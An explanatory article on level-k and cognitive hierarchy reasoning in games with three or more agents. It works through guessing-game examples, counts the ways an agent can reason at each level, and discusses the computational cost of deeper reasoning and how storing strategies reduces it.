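# Level-k reasoning in repeated games with three or more agents: why the cost of depth grows and why agents stop at low levels

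## What is level-k reasoning, and what does repeating the game change?

Level-k reasoning is a model of how people, firms or computer programs make choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent starts with a simple assumption about how the others would behave if they gave the problem no thought, and works out the best reply. It may then suppose that the others have done the same and work out the best reply to that, and so on for a limited number of steps. The number of steps, k, is the agent's level. Economists proposed the model in the mid-1990s to explain why people in laboratory games departed in regular ways from the predictions of standard game theory.

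A game consists of players, or agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff for each agent that depends on everyone's actions. When a group plays the same game repeatedly, the game played in each round is called the stage game. A belief assigns a probability to each combination of actions the other agents might choose, and a best response is an action with the highest expected payoff given that belief. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Equilibrium therefore requires agents to respond rationally and to hold correct beliefs (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*). A level-k agent responds rationally to its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong.

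### Guessing two thirds of the average

The standard example is a guessing game. Every member of a large group names a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. Players who tie share the prize. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 people.

In the only equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. If the highest guess were 40, two thirds of the average would be below 40, and the player who guessed 40 would have had a better chance with a lower number. The same argument applies to every positive number. A player can also reach 0 by ruling out bad guesses. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 66.7 makes no sense. If everyone sees this, a guess above 44.4 makes no sense either, then one above 29.6, and so on. To reach 0 this way, each player must be rational, must believe that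 the others are, must believe that they believe it, and so on without end.

A level-k player takes a different route. Level 0 guesses 50, either because that is the average of random guesses or because 50 is the number that comes to mind. Level 1 expects an average of 50 and guesses two thirds of it, 33.3. Level 2 expects everyone else to guess 33.3 and answers with 22.2, and level 3 answers that with 14.8. In general, level k guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 without reaching it in any finite number of steps. (The formula ignores the pull of a player's own guess on the average, which is slight in a group this large.)

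Crossing out starts from 100 and leaves a range of guesses at each stage, while the level-k ladder starts from 50 and gives a single guess at each level. If Nagel had used only one half as the multiplier, the two would have been hard to tell apart, because halving 100 gives 50 and both then go to 25 and 12.5. With two thirds, they produce different numbers.

John Maynard Keynes described the idea in 1936, when he compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces and the prize goes to the reader whose picks best match the average preference. He believed some players practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of guessing what others will guess. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, quote Oskar Morgenstern's more sceptical remark from 1935 that the chain of imagined reactions "breaks off comparatively soon". Crawford,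 Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, trace the formal models to Nagel and to Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson. Stahl and Wilson's own experiment, reported in *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995), looked for five types of player in games with three actions per player. The types differed in their beliefs about the other players and in how well they could find the best action given those beliefs.

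### Two rules for n players

Write uᵢ for the payoff of agent i. Its belief gives each other agent j a probability bⱼ(aⱼ) of choosing action aⱼ. If the others choose independently, the expected payoff of an action a is

Uᵢ(a) = Σ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ) × (the product of bⱼ(aⱼ) over all j ≠ i),

where the sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the others' actions. Let BRᵢ(b) stand for the action that makes this largest. The level-k rule is then

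Lᵢ(k) = BRᵢ(b), with bⱼ = Lⱼ(k − 1) for every j ≠ i.

In words, the agent takes all the others to be exactly one level below itself. Camerer and his co-authors proposed the cognitive hierarchy, in which the agent expects a mix of all the lower levels:

Cᵢ(k) = BRᵢ(b), with bⱼ = gₖ(0)Cⱼ(0) + gₖ(1)Cⱼ(1) + … + gₖ(k − 1)Cⱼ(k − 1) for every j ≠ i,

gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

Here f(h) is the share of the population that reasons at level h. The agent correctly judges the relative proportions of the levels below its own, but leaves out everyone at its own level or higher. Camerer and colleagues model f with the Poisson distribution, f(h) = e^(−τ) τʰ / h!, where τ is the average number of reasoning steps. The ratio of people at level k to people at level k − 1 is then τ/k, which falls as k rises. This fits the idea that each extra step strains working memory more, so fewer and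 fewer people take it.

The two rules agree up to level 1 and then part. Take τ = 1.5, the value that Camerer and colleagues suggest for predicting new games. A level-2 agent in the cognitive hierarchy thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1. It therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and guesses 26.7 where the level-k rule gives 22.2. Repeating the calculation for the higher levels gives these guesses:

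| Level | Level-k rule | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 22.5 |

As the level rises, level-k guesses keep falling towards 0, while cognitive hierarchy guesses settle at about 22.3 because even a very high-level agent in the hierarchy takes into account that most people reason at low levels. Under the level-k rule, a level-5 agent believes that everyone else is at level 4, although with τ = 1.5 fewer than 5 per cent of the population are. A level-5 agent in the hierarchy believes that the others are spread across levels 0 to 4, which contain 98 per cent of the population, and gives those levels the right relative proportions.

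In some games, the level-k rule makes successive levels alternate between opposite choices. Camerer and colleagues discuss a market that many firms can enter at the same time, but which has room for only a share d of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 otherwise, while a firm that stays out earns 0.5. Level 0 enters half the time, so level 1 enters when d is above one half. Under the level-k rule, level 2 expects every other firm to enter when d is above one half and none to enter when it is below, so it does the opposite of level 1. Level 3 reverses the choice again. In the hierarchy with τ = 1.5, level 2 enters when d is between 0.2 and 0.5 or above 0.8, because the lower levels leave room in those ranges.

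Both rules assume that level-0 players choose independently of each other, which has no effect with two players. In a "stag hunt", each player chooses between a safe action that pays x, between 0 and 1, and a risky action that pays 1 if everyone takes it and 0 otherwise. A level-1 agent with one partner who chooses at random takes the risky action if x is below 0.5. With two partners who choose at random and independently, both take the risky action only a quarter of the time, so the threshold drops to 0.25. But if the agent thought that its two partners would always make the same random choice, the threshold would return to 0.5. Liu and Ziegler follow the usual practice of assuming independence, and note that the assumption may matter with more than two players.

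Both rules make sense even if nobody plays at level 0. Crawford and colleagues explain that level 0 is how a level-1 player models the others, and how a level-2 player thinks a level-1 player models them. They report that the estimated frequency of level 0 in real groups is usually zero or small. Level 0 still strongly influences the predictions because every higher level builds on it.

### What the agents learn from earlier rounds

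Players new to a game can reason only from its rules. *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a book chapter that further tests the model of Camerer and his co-authors, describes that model as one of one-shot games and the opening of repeated games. The model needs another assumption to predict play from the second round on.

Nagel's groups played four rounds with the same members. After each round, the experimenter wrote every guess and the average on the blackboard. Once players had seen these results, 50 no longer described unreasoned play well, so Nagel replaced it with the previous round's average, m. A level-k agent then guesses m × (2/3)ᵏ. If the last average was 36, a level-1 agent guesses 24 and a level-2 agent guesses 16. The level-1 agent is responding as if the others will repeat their last guesses. Every higher level is calculated from the level-0 guess, so the guesses at all levels change when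 the average does.

With a moving anchor, guesses can fall a long way without anyone thinking harder. Imagine a large group in which everybody reasons at level 2 in every round. The averages over four rounds are 22.2, 9.9, 4.4 and 2.0. An observer who left the anchor at 50 would classify the same players as level 2, then 4, then 6, then 8, and would report a remarkable growth in sophistication. (The people in Nagel's experiment mostly stayed near two steps, measured from the moving anchor.)

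Agents can also revise their beliefs about one another. In *A Bayesian Level-k Model in n-Person Games*, level-0 players adjust their actions to past play, while higher-level players update their beliefs about their opponents' levels and may change the level at which they respond from round to round. A player who expected an average of 33 and sees one of 24 may infer that the group is reasoning more deeply than expected, and reason one level higher in the next round.

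Repeating a game makes the future matter as well as the past, because what an agent does now may change what the others do later. In a guessing game with 15 players, this effect is tiny. Crawford and colleagues think that players in the classic guessing experiments could plausibly ignore it, except in groups of three. Repetition also doesn't change the equilibrium of that game, in which everyone guesses 0 in every round.

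In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) studies a version in which a player whose partner cooperates earns 50 by defecting and at most 48 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. Within a single round, defecting is therefore the best response to any belief about the partner. Every level from 1 upwards defects, so we cannot tell shallow thinkers from deep ones by analysing each round separately.

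Gill and Rosokha therefore attach the level to a repeated-game strategy, a rule that specifies what to do in every round after every possible history. One such strategy is to always defect. Another, Grim, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect in every later round. Level 0 picks a strategy at random from a list, level 1 picks the best strategy against that random choice, and level 2 picks the best strategy against level 1. With their payoffs, it is an equilibrium for both players to use Grim, and also for both to always defect. Earlier experiments on repeated games measured the level of the choice in a single round, so "level" can mean different things in two papers that seem to study the same question.

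### Steps taken, steps possible, steps expected

Someone who guesses 22.2 in the first round acts as a level-2 player, but may have been unable to think any further, or may have reasoned all the way to 0 and doubted that the others would get past 33.3. Alaoui and Penta (2017), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, distinguish these cases. They call the level an agent's action shows its behavioural level, and the highest level it can conceive of in that game its cognitive bound. The agent's beliefs about its opponents are separate from both. Their example is a player who understands five steps but expects the opponent to play at level 2, and so plays at level 3. In simple cases like this one, the behavioural level is either the cognitive bound or one more than the level the agent expects of the others, whichever is smaller.

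An observed level is therefore only a minimum for how deeply the agent can reason. Liu and Ziegler find the same ambiguity in the term "level-k", which some economists use for the reasoning a player carries out and others for a restriction on the player's beliefs. In their framework, every player can reason without limit but stops at some level because of their beliefs about the other players. They conclude that experimenters can interpret an estimated distribution of levels as players' beliefs about their opponents, without assuming a hard limit on anyone's reasoning.

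Sometimes even an agent's behavioural level can't be inferred from its actions. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a negotiation over how to divide some items. A level-1 agent answers a level-0 proposal of s with q − s, for a fixed quantity q. A level-2 agent answers that with q − (q − s), which is s again, so it makes the same proposal as a level-0 agent.

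An agent's expectations about how many steps the others will reason also take longer to describe as the group grows. A single level may be enough for one opponent, but with several the agent needs an expectation for each, and their levels may differ. If players allow for a mix of lower levels, a level-2 player's choice depends on how many of the others it believes are at level 0 and how many at level 1. A level-3 player must therefore form a belief about the level-2 player's beliefs before it can predict that player's choice, as *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) points out.

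## How many ways can an agent reason at level k when there are three or more agents?

With two agents, an agent's level alone determines what it has to calculate, because it assumes its only opponent is one level below. With three or more, the calculation also depends on the level of each of the others and, from level 3, on what each of them believes about the rest.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2020) set out the problem in an appendix to *R2-B2*, which studies software agents that play repeated games with unknown payoffs. Levels 0 and 1 cause no difficulty. A level-0 agent ignores the others' reasoning. A level-1 agent assumes everyone else is at level 0, so it can treat them as one opponent that makes a single joint random choice. A level-2 agent can't do this, because the others may be at different levels.

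Dai and colleagues write the levels as a list, starting with agent 1. If agent 1 reasons at level 2, there are three patterns:

- [2, 1, 1]: agents 2 and 3 are both at level 1.
- [2, 1, 0]: agent 2 is at level 1 and agent 3 at level 0.
- [2, 0, 1]: agent 2 is at level 0 and agent 3 at level 1.

The pattern [2, 0, 0] is missing because an agent that expects level 0 from everyone is itself at level 1.

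Each pattern requires a different calculation. Under [2, 1, 0], agent 1 works out agent 2's best response to random play, then its own best response to that action combined with agent 3's random choice. Under [2, 0, 1], agents 2 and 3 swap roles. The swap matters whenever agents 2 and 3 have different aims. In one of the games Dai and colleagues use, two predators chase a prey. A predator that expects the prey to think ahead faces a different problem from one that expects the other predator to.

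Now suppose that agent 2 reasons at level 3 and takes agent 1 to be at level 2. It can't yet predict what agent 1 will do, because it doesn't know which of the three patterns agent 1 has in mind. Learning agent 3's true level would not settle the matter, since agent 1 may be wrong about agent 3. (Agent 1 is certainly wrong about agent 2, which all three patterns put at level 0 or 1.)

A variant of the guessing game shows how much can depend on the pattern. Three players each name a number, and each earns more the closer that number is to two thirds of the average of the other two. Levels 0 and 1 still guess 50 and 33.3. A level-2 player guesses 22.2 if it expects two level-1 opponents, but 27.8 if it expects one at level 1 and one at level 0. A level-3 player expects at least one opponent to be at level 2, which leaves these possibilities:

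| Guesses the level-3 player expects | Ways to arrive at them | Its own guess |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2 and 22.2 | 1 | 14.8 |
| 22.2 and 27.8 | 4 | 16.7 |
| 22.2 and 33.3 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 27.8 and 27.8 | 4 | 18.5 |
| 27.8 and 33.3 | 4 | 20.4 |
| 22.2 and 50 | 2 | 24.1 |
| 27.8 and 50 | 4 | 25.9 |

The middle column adds up to 21. Some rows contain several ways because either opponent can make a given guess, and because a level-2 player can arrive at 27.8 through two different patterns. The 21 ways lead to six different guesses, ranging from 14.8 to 25.9. A level-3 player can therefore guess higher than a level-2 player, which never happens when every player assumes that all the others are exactly one level below.

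### Counting the ways

Dai and colleagues give the three-agent example but no general formula. The count below is new and extends their example to any level and any number of agents. It assumes that a level-k agent believes all the others are below level k and at least one of them is at level k − 1. There are no other restrictions, so the others may be at different levels and hold different beliefs about the rest, as may the agents they imagine, down to level 0.

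Let M be the number of agents and S(k) the number of ways to reason at any level from 0 to k. Level 0 involves no beliefs about anyone, so S(0) = 1.

An agent at level 1 or above must ascribe a way of reasoning to each of the M − 1 others. If it can go no higher than level k, each of the others must be at a level from 0 to k − 1, which leaves S(k − 1) ways for each. It can combine them freely, so there are S(k − 1)^(M−1) combinations. Each combination fixes the agent's own level, which is one more than the highest level in the combination. The combinations therefore cover every way to reason at levels 1 to k, once each. Adding the single way to reason at level 0 gives

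S(k) = 1 + S(k − 1)^(M−1).

The number of ways to reason at exactly level k is S(k) − S(k − 1). With three agents, the successive values of S are 1, 2, 5, 26 and 677, and the middle column below lists the differences between consecutive values.

| Level | 2 agents | 3 agents | 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 721 |
| 4 | 1 | 651 | 389,016,271 |

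The same numbers arise in counting binary trees. We can draw an agent as a point, with a branch to each of the other agents as it imagines them, and continue until every branch ends at a level-0 agent. With three agents, the result is a binary tree, in which each point has two branches or none, and the agent's level is the height of the tree. Aho and Sloane (1973), in *Some Doubly Exponential Sequences*, count the binary trees of height at most n by removing the point at the root, which leaves two smaller trees. They obtain the same recurrence, in which each term is 1 more than the square of the previous term, and prove that from n = 1 onwards the nth term is the whole-number part of 1.5028^(2ⁿ).

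In that formula the exponent doubles with every level, so the number of digits roughly doubles too. Entry *A001699* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) continues the three-agent column with 457,653 at level 5 and 210,065,930,571 at level 6. With four agents, each point has three branches, and the number of digits roughly triples with each level. Another OEIS entry, *A135361* (McGarvey, 2007), gives the matching totals for these trees: 1, 2, 9, 730 and 389,017,001.

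With M agents, there are 2^(M−1) − 1 ways to reason at level 2, so the count roughly doubles with each added agent. It grows much faster at level 3, from 21 with three agents to 721 with four and 83,505 with five.

These figures measure how much an agent has to know or guess, not how long it has to calculate. An agent needs the equivalent of about ten yes-or-no answers to single out one of the 651 assignments, or 29 for level 4 with four agents, and it can then ignore the rest. Running time can grow even when there is only one assignment to consider. In *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), the number of simulations is of the order of Nᴷ for N players at level K.

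### Which assumption causes the growth

The explosion comes from the freedom to vary what the others believe. Suppose instead that each level is one fixed strategy, so that a level-2 agent acts in the same way whatever company it is in. An agent then needs to know only the level of each of the others. There are k^(M−1) ways to assign them levels from 0 to k − 1, and (k − 1)^(M−1) of these put nobody at level k − 1. That leaves

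k^(M−1) − (k − 1)^(M−1)

ways to reason at level k. With three agents this gives 1, 3, 5 and 7 for levels 1 to 4, in place of 1, 3, 21 and 651.

Some models of road traffic work like this. *Act to Reason* (2021) trains one driving policy for each level above 0, in traffic where all the other drivers use the policy one level down. It then trains a driver to switch between these policies in mixed traffic, where each of the N − 1 other drivers may use any of K policies. That makes K^(N−1) combinations, or 81 for five cars and three policies. The number still grows exponentially with the number of cars, but an extra level adds comparatively little, because a level-2 policy stays the same once training ends. The driver also keeps no record of what each of the other cars has done so far, and *Act to Reason* describes keeping one as prohibitive in crowded scenes.

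The count shrinks further if the others are interchangeable. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) gives the example of police at a protest, where the protest's intensity depends on how many peaceful and how many disruptive protestors arrive, not on who they are. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) applies the idea to firefighting and shows that the number of cases then grows only polynomially with the number of agents. With 20 agents and three possible actions, there are about 3.5 billion combinations of who does what, but only 231 ways to divide the agents among the actions.

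Both papers count actions, but the same argument works for levels if the other agents have the same payoffs and affect the outcome in the same way. Only the number of agents at each level then matters, so the patterns [2, 1, 0] and [2, 0, 1] count as one. If each level is also a fixed strategy, there are only k ways to reason at level k with three agents. The prey in the game with two predators could simplify its problem this way because the predators have identical payoffs, but a predator could not because its two opponents have different payoffs.

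The number of ways to reason at level k still grows very quickly when opponents are interchangeable, if their beliefs can vary. Two opponents at level 2 may hold different beliefs, so the agent has to count how many opponents hold each belief as well as how many are at each level. With three agents, there are 1, 2, 7 and 56 ways to reason at levels 1 to 4. The 56 ways at level 4 are far fewer than the 651 when the agent tells its opponents apart, but the number of digits still roughly doubles with each level in the long run.

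The standard level-k rule makes the strictest assumption. In *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020), drivers above level 0 assume that all other drivers are exactly one level below their own. This leaves one way to reason at each level, however many cars there are. The table compares the assumptions for levels 1 to 4.

| What the agent may assume about the others | 3 agents | 4 agents |
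|---|---|---|
| Any lower levels, any beliefs | 1, 3, 21, 651 | 1, 7, 721, 389,016,271 |
| The same, with interchangeable opponents | 1, 2, 7, 56 | 1, 3, 31, 8,401 |
| Any lower levels, one fixed strategy per level | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 7, 19, 37 |
| The same, with interchangeable opponents | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 6, 10 |
| Everyone at level k − 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In larger groups, these counts differ enormously. For a level-3 player in a group of 18, the size of Nagel's largest group, the free count is about 10⁸⁷. Treating opponents as interchangeable reduces it to 4.5 billion, while assuming fixed strategies instead reduces it to 129 million. Under both assumptions there are 153 ways, or one if everyone else is at level 2.

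The single way in the two-agent column also depends on the assumption that a level-k agent believes another agent is at level k − 1. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) uses a looser condition. There, k is a cognitive bound, the most steps an agent can reason, and the agent may hold any belief that puts all the others below k. If we count only beliefs that are certain, two agents have 1, 2, 4 and 8 ways for bounds 1 to 4, and three agents have 1, 4, 36 and 1,764. The extra ways belong to agents whose behavioural level is below their bound. If we count by behavioural level instead, there is only one way with two agents.

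### Putting probabilities on the assignments

An agent that can't tell which assignment is right can give each one a probability and choose the action with the highest expected payoff, but it still has to consider all of them. With three agents, a level-3 agent with no further information has to divide its belief among 21 assignments. It can shorten the list by giving some of them a probability of zero, but it needs a reason to rule them out.

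The list of possible level combinations is manageable when each level is a fixed strategy. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), each car keeps a separate set of probabilities for the level of every other car. It updates them as the others move, provided that the levels predict different moves. With four other cars and three possible levels, it stores 12 probabilities instead of one for each of the 81 combinations. If one driver's level were a clue to another's, the car would need probabilities for the combinations.

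Reasoning about other agents gets harder if they hold probabilities too. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes the Recursive Modeling Method, in which agent A is unsure how many steps agent B reasons and what B's payoffs are. A assigns probabilities to possible models of B, which may themselves contain probabilities over models of A. When A sees B act, it revises its belief about B and its estimate of what B now believes about A. The number of possible beliefs is then infinite, because a level-2 agent could think an opponent is at level 1 with a probability of 60 per cent, 61 per cent or anything in between.

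The cognitive hierarchy model avoids this even though it uses probabilities. All its agents work from the same distribution of levels, so an agent's level determines its beliefs, and there is again one way to reason at each level. Strzalecki calls this property "level determines beliefs" and notes that models in the literature typically have it. The standard level-k rule also has it. Strzalecki's most general model drops the property, so agents at the same level can hold different beliefs about one another.

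### Why larger groups might favour low levels

Dai and colleagues conclude that agents in games with more than two players are "expected to display a stronger preference to reasoning at low levels" than agents in two-player games. Even with two agents, each extra level requires one more optimisation, which they note fits Camerer and colleagues' observation that people usually stop at level 2 or below. With a third agent, an agent must also find out which assignment applies.

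This is an expectation, not a measured result. Dai and colleagues set the agents' levels themselves in the experiments with their algorithm, so the agents could not choose a low one. They also rely on the expectation in their analysis, which covers three or more agents only up to level 2 on the grounds that agents tend to stay at low levels.

The argument applies to agents that try to find the right assignment. An agent that assumes everyone else is one level below it has no more to find out in a group of 18 than in a pair. In a guessing game, it doesn't have to think about individuals, because only the average guess matters. Most players in Nagel's groups stayed near level 2, for which the free count is between 16,383 and 131,071. They can hardly have gone through the assignments one by one, so they must have simplified the problem in some way.

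The expectation is hard to test in practice. Many early level-k experiments used larger groups, but Liu and Ziegler note that such designs make it hard to isolate one player's influence on the others, and that much of the later literature therefore moved to two-player games. Those games allow only one way to reason at each level, so they can't show what changes when a third player joins.

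## What does each extra level cost to compute, and can the cost be avoided?

The standard level-k rule allows only one level assignment, but an agent still has to work out what the others will do under it. With three or more agents, the most direct method of doing this takes exponentially longer as the level rises.

Ritchie Lee and David Wolpert count the steps this takes in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, which models two pilots whose aircraft come too close while a warning system tells each of them to climb or descend. A pilot in the model draws some candidate manoeuvres at random, simulates the encounter many times with each, and picks the one with the best average result. The simulations require a prediction of what the other pilot will do, so the model runs the same procedure for that pilot, one level down.

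With N players at level K, every player's run sets off N − 1 runs at level K − 1, one for each of the others. Each of those sets off N − 1 runs at level K − 2, and so on down to level 1. Level 0 needs no run because its behaviour is given in advance. The total is

N × [1 + (N − 1) + (N − 1)² + … + (N − 1)^(K−1)].

Three players at level 3 need 3 runs at level 3, 6 at level 2 and 12 at level 1, or 21 in total. Lee and Wolpert describe the total for N players and K levels as of the order of Nᴷ, polynomial in the number of players and exponential in the number of levels. With two players, each player has only one opponent, so the total is 2K and each extra level adds two runs. With three players, each extra level roughly doubles the total, and with ten it multiplies the total by about nine.

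### Storing each strategy

Most of those runs repeat earlier work. Call the three players A, B and C. To reason at level 3, A needs the level-2 strategies of B and C. B's level-2 strategy depends on the level-1 strategies of A and C, and C's depends on those of A and B, so A's level-1 strategy is computed twice. When all three players reason at level 3, the 12 runs at level 1 produce only three different strategies, each four times.

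Working up from the lowest level avoids repeated computation. An agent, or a researcher simulating the whole group, computes and stores everyone's level-1 strategy, then uses the stored strategies to compute everyone's level-2 strategy, and so on. Three players and three levels need nine computations. If the players have the same payoffs, options and information, they share one strategy per level, so three computations are enough.

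| Players | Level | Direct method | Storing each strategy | Storing, players alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 93 | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 910 | 30 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 73,810 | 50 | 5 |

With two players who differ, storing computed strategies saves nothing, because no strategy comes up twice. The table covers the whole group. A single level-3 player saves less by storing strategies, avoiding one run out of seven in a group of three and 71 out of 91 in a group of ten.

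The highway model in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* treats its drivers as alike, so it needs only one policy per level. It stops at level 3, which takes three rounds of training regardless of the number of cars, though each round takes longer in heavier traffic because the computer has to simulate every car. In each round, the other drivers are part of the environment, so training is an ordinary single-agent problem.

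Storing results is harder when every car is in a different position and the positions keep changing. *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulates junctions without traffic lights. Each car compares all 1,296 possible sequences of four moves, where each move is one of six basic actions. The computer does this for every car at level 0, then at level 1, and so on. The work still grows with the number of cars and levels, and the simulation repeats it every quarter of a second.

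Tian and colleagues therefore do the calculation beforehand for many situations and train a neural network to reproduce the answers. The network chose the same action as the full calculation in 97.8 per cent of new test situations. A decision at any level then takes one pass through the network, which made it practical to simulate 30 cars on a road system with 15 junctions. The remaining errors can add up. With an earlier training method, small mistakes carried one simulated car into positions its training examples did not cover, and it failed to steer around the central island of a roundabout. Adding examples from the positions the network itself reached solved the problem.

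Storage saves even more computation in the cognitive hierarchy, because each agent has to predict all the lower levels, not just the next one down. Without storage, an agent at level k in a group of n needs nᵏ computations, counting level 0 as one, so the number doubles with each level even in a pair. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) applies the hierarchy to two agents who plan over many steps and can both see the full situation. It shows that if the agent stores each solution, the number of planning problems grows only in proportion to the level. With this method, level 10 requires 20 planning problems, compared with 1,024 without storage.

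Repetition adds to the cost as well. *Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* (2012) extends the pilot model to games with many rounds, such as a contest between the operator of a power grid and an attacker who has taken over one of its generators. If every decision in every round counts as a separate point in the calculation, the cost rises with the Kth power of the number of decisions. A hundred rounds at level 2 would then cost about 10,000 times as much as one. Instead, each player in the extended model chooses a single policy before the first round and applies it in all of them, and the complexity no longer depends on the number of rounds. (A policy that responds to the history of play brings a cost of its own.)

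*Counter-Factual Reinforcement Learning* saves more time by assuming that player B learns its level-1 policy in the same way that player A imagines B learning it. One stored policy can then represent both the real B and A's model of B. All the savings in the table rely on some version of this assumption.

### When storing fails

If players assign different levels to one another, "B at level 2" no longer describes a single strategy. With three players, each has three ways to reason at level 2 and 21 at level 3, so a complete store for levels 1 to 3 needs 75 entries instead of nine. The policy-switching driver in *Act to Reason* avoids the larger store but needs one extra round of training.

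Computation can grow much faster with each level when players have private information. Each pilot in Lee and Wolpert's model has a noisy view of the encounter, and neither knows exactly what the other sees. A pilot who simulates the encounter 100 times may have to imagine the other pilot seeing 100 different things and work out a response to each. With three players and no stored results, a level-3 player would need 1 + 200 + 40,000 = 40,201 runs. The formula above gives seven because it allows only one run for each imagined player. Storing results helps only if the same observation comes up again.

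Lee and Wolpert also reduce the work by reusing random draws. The first version of their procedure draws a new set of random events for every candidate move. The improved version keeps the same draws wherever the player's own move can't affect them. This also makes the comparison between moves fairer, since a poor move can't win just because it got luckier draws.

### Averaging over what the others might do

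Even if the agent has stored every strategy, it still has to combine its predictions. To compute the expected payoff of an action, it adds up the results of every combination of the others' actions. If each agent has ten actions, two others can produce 100 combinations and nine others can produce a billion, and the agent has to go through them all for each of its own ten actions. Describing the game takes just as much work. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) notes that n players with m actions each have mⁿ combinations, and that in general a payoff table needs an entry for every one.

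Under the standard level-k rule, it is mainly level 1 that has to average over all combinations of the opponents' actions, because it expects them to play randomly. A level-2 agent expects each opponent to take one particular action, so it has only one combination to consider unless some opponent is indifferent between several actions. In a cognitive hierarchy, every level above 0 gives some weight to random play, so it has to average over all the combinations. The same is true of an agent that is unsure of the others' levels, if opponents at different levels would take different actions.

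If the other agents are interchangeable, counting how many take each action also shortens this list, from a billion combinations to 48,620. If the actions are the numbers 0 to 9 and only their total matters, the list shrinks to 82 cases.

An agent can find the probabilities of these cases without first listing the billion combinations. *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* uses a method that adds one agent at a time. Suppose two protestors each go to site A or site B, and the first has a 50 per cent chance of choosing A and the second an 80 per cent chance. After the first protestor, the table has two equally likely entries, one person at A or one at B. Adding the second gives 40 per cent for two people at A, 50 per cent for one at each site, and 10 per cent for two at B. The table doesn't record who went where, even though the protestors have different probabilities.

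Sampling also avoids listing every combination. The pilot model draws a limited number of possible outcomes and averages over them. The estimate's precision depends on the number of draws and how much the payoff varies, not on the number of combinations. A small sample can still miss a rare combination with a very large payoff.

### Planning with beliefs about beliefs

Models of planning under uncertainty combine all these computational demands. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent plans several steps ahead without seeing its situation directly, and keeps a probability for each state the world might be in. An interactive POMDP adds other agents, so the agent also needs probabilities for what they believe, including what they believe about it.

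*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) illustrates this with two agents in front of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the safe door scores 10, opening the other scores −100, and listening scores −1. An agent that listens hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Suppose the first agent knows that the second starts with no idea where the tiger is. After both have listened once, the second agent believes the tiger is on the left with a probability of either 85 or 15 per cent. The first agent can't tell which, because it didn't hear what the second one heard. After they listen again, the probability could be 97, 50 or 3 per cent. If the first agent doesn't know the second one's starting belief either, any probability from 0 to 100 per cent is possible.

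*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes "an infinity" of possible models of another agent. An agent can limit itself to M models at each level, but each of those has M models below it, so reasoning at level l takes as much work as solving about Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4. Even a single POMDP with a fixed number of steps is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve every case.

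Hoang and Low call the effect of adding levels the "curse of nested reasoning" because it worsens the other two difficulties, the number of possible beliefs and the number of possible histories. They address this by assuming that the other agent sees the state perfectly and thinks that everyone else does too. The other agent's strategy at each level then depends only on the actual state, so the planner can compute it once and store it. The planner still has its own uncertainty, which it handles as an ordinary POMDP. Hoang and Low prove for the lowest level that the error from this assumption is small when the agents' sensors and actions are reliable, and they conjecture that the simplified strategy then approximates the full one well.

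Hoang and Low consider one other agent. With several other agents, an exact planner has to consider every combination of their possible models and every combination of their actions. Sonu, Chen and Doshi address both problems in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, where police send two units to three protest sites. The police in the model keep a separate belief about each protestor, so the memory for these beliefs grows in proportion to the size of the crowd. They also treat protestors of the same kind as anonymous and count only how many go to each site. The table compares the computing times of a program that exploits this structure and one that does not.

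| Protestors | 2 steps ahead, all combinations | 2 steps ahead, counts | 3 steps ahead, all combinations | 3 steps ahead, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 s | 0.55 s | 19 s | 17 s |
| 3 | 3 s | 0.56 s | 38 s | 17 s |
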